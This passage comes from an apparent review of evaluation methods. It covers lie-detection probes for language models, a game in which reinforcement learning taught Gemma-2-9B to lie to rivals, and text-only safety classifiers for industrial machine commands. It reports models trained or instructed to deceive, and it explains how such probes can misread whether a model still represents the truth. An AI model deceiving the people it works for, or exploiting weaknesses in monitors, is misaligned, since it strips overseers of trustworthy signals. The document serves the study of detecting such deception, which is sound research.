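Lie-detection probes raise a similar problem, because researchers often create lies by asking the model for them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the usual method. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the experimenter inserts the same statement as the model's reply in both conditions. A probe then learns to tell from the activations over the reply which instruction came before it. The last five tokens are left out so that the probe cannot use the end of the statement to judge whether it is true.

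The label in this method is "the instruction asked for deception", while the property of interest is usually "the model lied". Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calculates how often the two agree when the model writes its own answers. Let *d*ₕ be the share of false answers under the honest instruction and *d*_d the share under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of each, the labels agree on a proportion

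γ = ½ · [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*_d]

of the trials. A model that obeys both instructions has *d*ₕ = 0 and *d*_d = 1, so γ = 1. Being told to lie and lying are then the same label, and the data cannot show which one a probe detects. Gemma-2-9B behaved this way in Jayabahu's experiments. Llama-3.1-8B was less obedient, with *d*ₕ = 0.118 and *d*_d = 0.688, which gives γ = 0.785 and leaves roughly a fifth of the trials on which the labels disagree.

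Only those disagreements can separate the two readings. An experimenter needs 500 trials to expect 25 disagreements if γ is 0.95, and 2,500 trials if γ is 0.99. If γ is 1, no number of trials is enough, which is again a failure of overlap.

Jayabahu then tested the version with inserted replies, using replies that mention no value and so cannot be false. No trial contained a lie, so an AUROC for lying was undefined. The probe still separated the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000 when the training and test data shared episodes and 0.66 to 0.95 when whole episodes and wordings were held out. It could do so because the activations over the reply also depend on the text before it, so they can carry information about the system prompt even when the reply is identical. The test is in effect a null-input baseline that removes the lie but keeps the instruction. Probes trained this way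 may detect an intention to deceive, as Natarajan and colleagues believe, or only the presence of the instruction.

The same ambiguity can make a probe appear to show that a model has hidden the truth. Jayabahu's main experiment is a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. On every ally trial, the true bit and the answer that the rules prescribe are identical, so a probe trained on ally trials could be learning either. On every rival trial they are opposites. Swapping the labels turns each correctly ordered pair into an incorrectly ordered one and leaves ties alone, so for any such probe

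AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Reinforcement learning had taught a version of Gemma-2-9B to lie to every rival. A probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, while a second probe, trained on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the secret bit. The first probe was probably following the prescribed answer or the model's own reply, which were the same on these trials. Someone who assumed that it measured truth might wrongly conclude from its score that the model had stopped representing the bit.

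The second probe also trained on about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so breaking the tie may not explain all of the gain. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may also be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial detected nothing in the early layers but reached 1.000 in later ones. This is evidence against simple copying, though no model lied reliably in that variant.

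Ordinary validation on ally trials does not reveal the problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B. One was refitted on that wording, and the other was fitted on a reference wording and kept fixed. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC for the truth of 0.080 and the fixed probe had 0.986.

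### When the classifier cannot see what decides the label

A label can also depend on something outside the input. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) studies this with typed commands to industrial machines. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when the light curtain, a beam that detects people near the machine, is clear, and unsafe when someone is blocking it. The command doesn't mention the curtain, so its whole text is residue for this label.

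They built 15 pairs, each combining one command with two machine states that require opposite answers. In 12 of the pairs, only one variable differs between the states. A classifier that receives only the text gets the same input twice. If it answers "allow" with probability *q*, it is right about the safe state with probability *q* and about the unsafe state with probability 1 − *q*. The expected number of correct answers per pair is

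*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1,

so its expected accuracy is exactly 50%, however large the model is. Taukoor and colleagues count a pair as solved only if both answers are correct. A classifier that always answers the same way solves none. One that answers independently at random solves a pair with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one quarter.

They tested four language models with the text alone, then with the machine's safety rules added, and then with the current state as well. Each answer is the most common outcome of five calls. They also swapped the two states in each pair as a check, which should reverse both answers. The accuracy column covers all 50 combinations of command and state in the experiment, 33 of them unsafe.

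| Model | Accuracy, text only | Pairs solved, text only | Pairs solved, text and rules | Pairs solved, text, rules and state | Pairs correctly reversed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 66% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

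Given only the text, Mistral Small scored 32 points higher than Mistral 7B. One model denied every command and the other allowed every command, so the gap reflects only the mix of labels. The three pairs solved without the state came from random variation between calls with identical prompts. Adding the state made a correct answer possible but didn't guarantee one, and Llama still denied nearly everything.

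Two guard models received only the text of the commands. Of 28 commands whose safety depends on the machine's state, Llama Guard 3 flagged none and Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12. Granite's flags can't have been based on that state, and it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers considered harmless under normal conditions.

If a text-only classifier clearly exceeds the ceiling, that is evidence of a fault in the experiment rather than of good judgement. Suppose it solved 12 of the 15 pairs. Independent random answers would do that well less than once in 50,000 attempts. More likely, the state leaked into the input, perhaps through a timestamp or the order of the items, or the classifier could compare the two halves of a pair, as entrants did with the Hateful Memes test set.

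The 50% ceiling applies only to balanced pairs. In a real factory, text and state are probably related, because operators seldom ask for more speed while someone is standing in the beam. If *p*_c is the share of requests for command *c* that arrive in an unsafe state, the best accuracy that any text-only classifier can expect is the average of

max(*p*_c, 1 − *p*_c)

over all requests. For a command that arrives in an unsafe state one time in ten, always allowing it is 90% accurate. A score of 90% on logs from that factory would be above 50% but would still involve no knowledge of the light curtain, and every error would be an unsafe command that the classifier had allowed.

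The pairs are good for diagnosing missing information, but they give little evidence of how often it matters. Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and no machine ran any of the commands. A program that directly applied the rules solved all 15 pairs, but the correct answers came from those same rules.

### Choosing a remedy and paying for it

Crossing the factors artificially gives the most direct evidence, as in Devbunova's four groups or the rival trials in Jayabahu's game. It is less realistic, though, and the artificial items can introduce their own cues. In Devbunova's first attempt, the rewriting model sometimes filled in an answer to the question it had written. The standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of those multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, compared with 94% to 95% without the answers. Crossing also requires labelled examples of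 the rare combination. For a lie detector, that means examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have until after the model has caused trouble.

If there are too few such examples for training, a researcher can train the probe on the ordinary data and keep them to test it in a condition where the tie is broken. A failure is then hard to interpret, because the new condition usually differs in other ways too. When Jayabahu tested probes trained on the stated bit, unchanged, on the version where the model had to infer it, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes retrained on that version reached 1.000, so the information was present in a form that the original probes could not use. A success is easier to interpret but applies only to the condition tested.

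Changing the question can remove the tie. Taukoor and colleagues gave the model the machine's state, which turned an unanswerable question into one about reasoning. Randomised holdouts change the question from what a particular closed model trained on to how well an attack works on models with a known split. Natarajan and colleagues suggest replacing the search for a universal lie detector with probes for specific threats. They found that the wording of the paired instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes. On a dataset where models lie under pressure, the probe with the standard wording had an AUROC of 0.374, while one with wording about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Choosing the best wording for each of ten datasets raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper estimate. A developer who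 relies on probes for specific threats also gives up protection against kinds of deception that nobody thought to specify.

The easiest remedy is to narrow the claim, which requires no new data. Researchers can say that a probe trained on paired instructions separates those instructions, and that the standard probe in Devbunova's study detects benchmark format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar restriction for multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, whose scores measure what a model knows and not whether it would refuse to tell a user. A narrower claim is easier to defend but leaves the original safety question unanswered. A developer who needs that answer before releasing a model will still have to run one of the other experiments.
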